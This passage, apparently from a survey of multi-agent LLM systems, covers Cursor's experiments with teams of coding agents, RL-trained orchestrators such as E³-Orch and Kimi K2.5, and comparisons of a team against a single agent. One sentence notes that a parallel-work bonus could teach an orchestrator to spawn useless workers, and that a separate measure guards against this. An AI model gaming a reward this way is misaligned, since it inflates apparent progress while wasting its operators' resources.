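Most of these tests use tasks that a single agent can attempt, but developers have also tried teams on jobs too large for one agent. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at Cursor, which makes a programming tool. At first, all the agents had equal status and chose tasks from a shared file, which they locked while changing it. Some held the lock too long or failed while holding it, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then removed the locks and rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and no agent took charge of the project as a whole.

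Cursor then separated the roles. Planners study the code and create tasks, and they can start more planners for specific areas. Workers complete one task each and do not coordinate with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts afresh. Hundreds of workers ran at once with few conflicts, and in about a week they wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser.

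The company also removed the integrator, a role meant to check quality and resolve conflicts, because it held up the work and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves. Lin concludes that too little structure leads to duplicated and conflicting work, while too much makes the team fragile. In Cursor's experience, the wording of the prompts mattered more than the models or the software around them.

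Fortune (2026) described the results as buggy and incomplete, and noted that running hundreds of agents for days is expensive. Lin later wrote in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor never intended the browser for outside use and expected imperfections. Cursor had no comparison team with the same budget, and it changed the roles, the judging and the restarts together, so we cannot tell from its experience which change helped most.

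The browser project is consistent with the small losses that Kim and colleagues found on software faults. Repairing one fault is often a single chain of steps, and an agent can keep the relevant code in its context. A browser has many parts that workers can build separately, and its code is too large to fit in any one agent's context.

### Training an orchestrator

People wrote the prompts for Cursor's planners, but reinforcement learning can also train an orchestrator to divide work. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the orchestrator and leaves the workers unchanged. The orchestrator then faces a single-agent decision problem, like an agent in a Dec-POMDP whose partner follows a fixed policy. This limits the orchestrator to learning how best to use the workers it has.

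*E³-Orch* rewards the orchestrator for how well the team does the task and for complete plans that the workers can carry out, then subtracts the cost of running the team. *AOrchestra* also balances performance against cost, using an adjustable weight, much as the designer of the firefighting teams balanced reward against planning time. The orchestrator can therefore learn not to create a worker whose contribution wouldn't justify its cost.

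*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reviews a much larger system, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its trained orchestrator creates up to 100 workers, which together take up to 1,500 steps. The reward is

r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish,

where the three terms reward good results, parallel work and finishing. A bonus for parallel work could teach the orchestrator to create workers that achieve nothing, so a separate measure distinguishes real parallel progress from padding. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ also change over the course of training. Training begins with part of the system frozen and continues with all of it. The successor, K2.6, allows 300 workers and 4,000 steps, but Moonshot has not published the full training method for others to reproduce.

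One test of an orchestrated team conflicts with the equal-budget results. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) reports an average score of 51.5 on eight benchmarks for a team with a trained planner. The best single agent scored 39.2. When it revised its answer three times, using about as many tokens as the team, it scored 42.4. However, the team could choose among a pool of workers, while the single agent always used the same model. The 9-point gain could therefore come from choosing a suitable worker for each task as well as from dividing the work. Revising an answer without outside feedback may also be a poor use of extra tokens.

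An orchestrator's advantage also depends on the test material. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* trains its orchestrator on standard problems hidden among 30 to 90 pieces of unrelated problems, so that a single worker reading everything would not already do as well as a team. This gives the orchestrator something to learn, but its advantage may not carry over to the original short problems.
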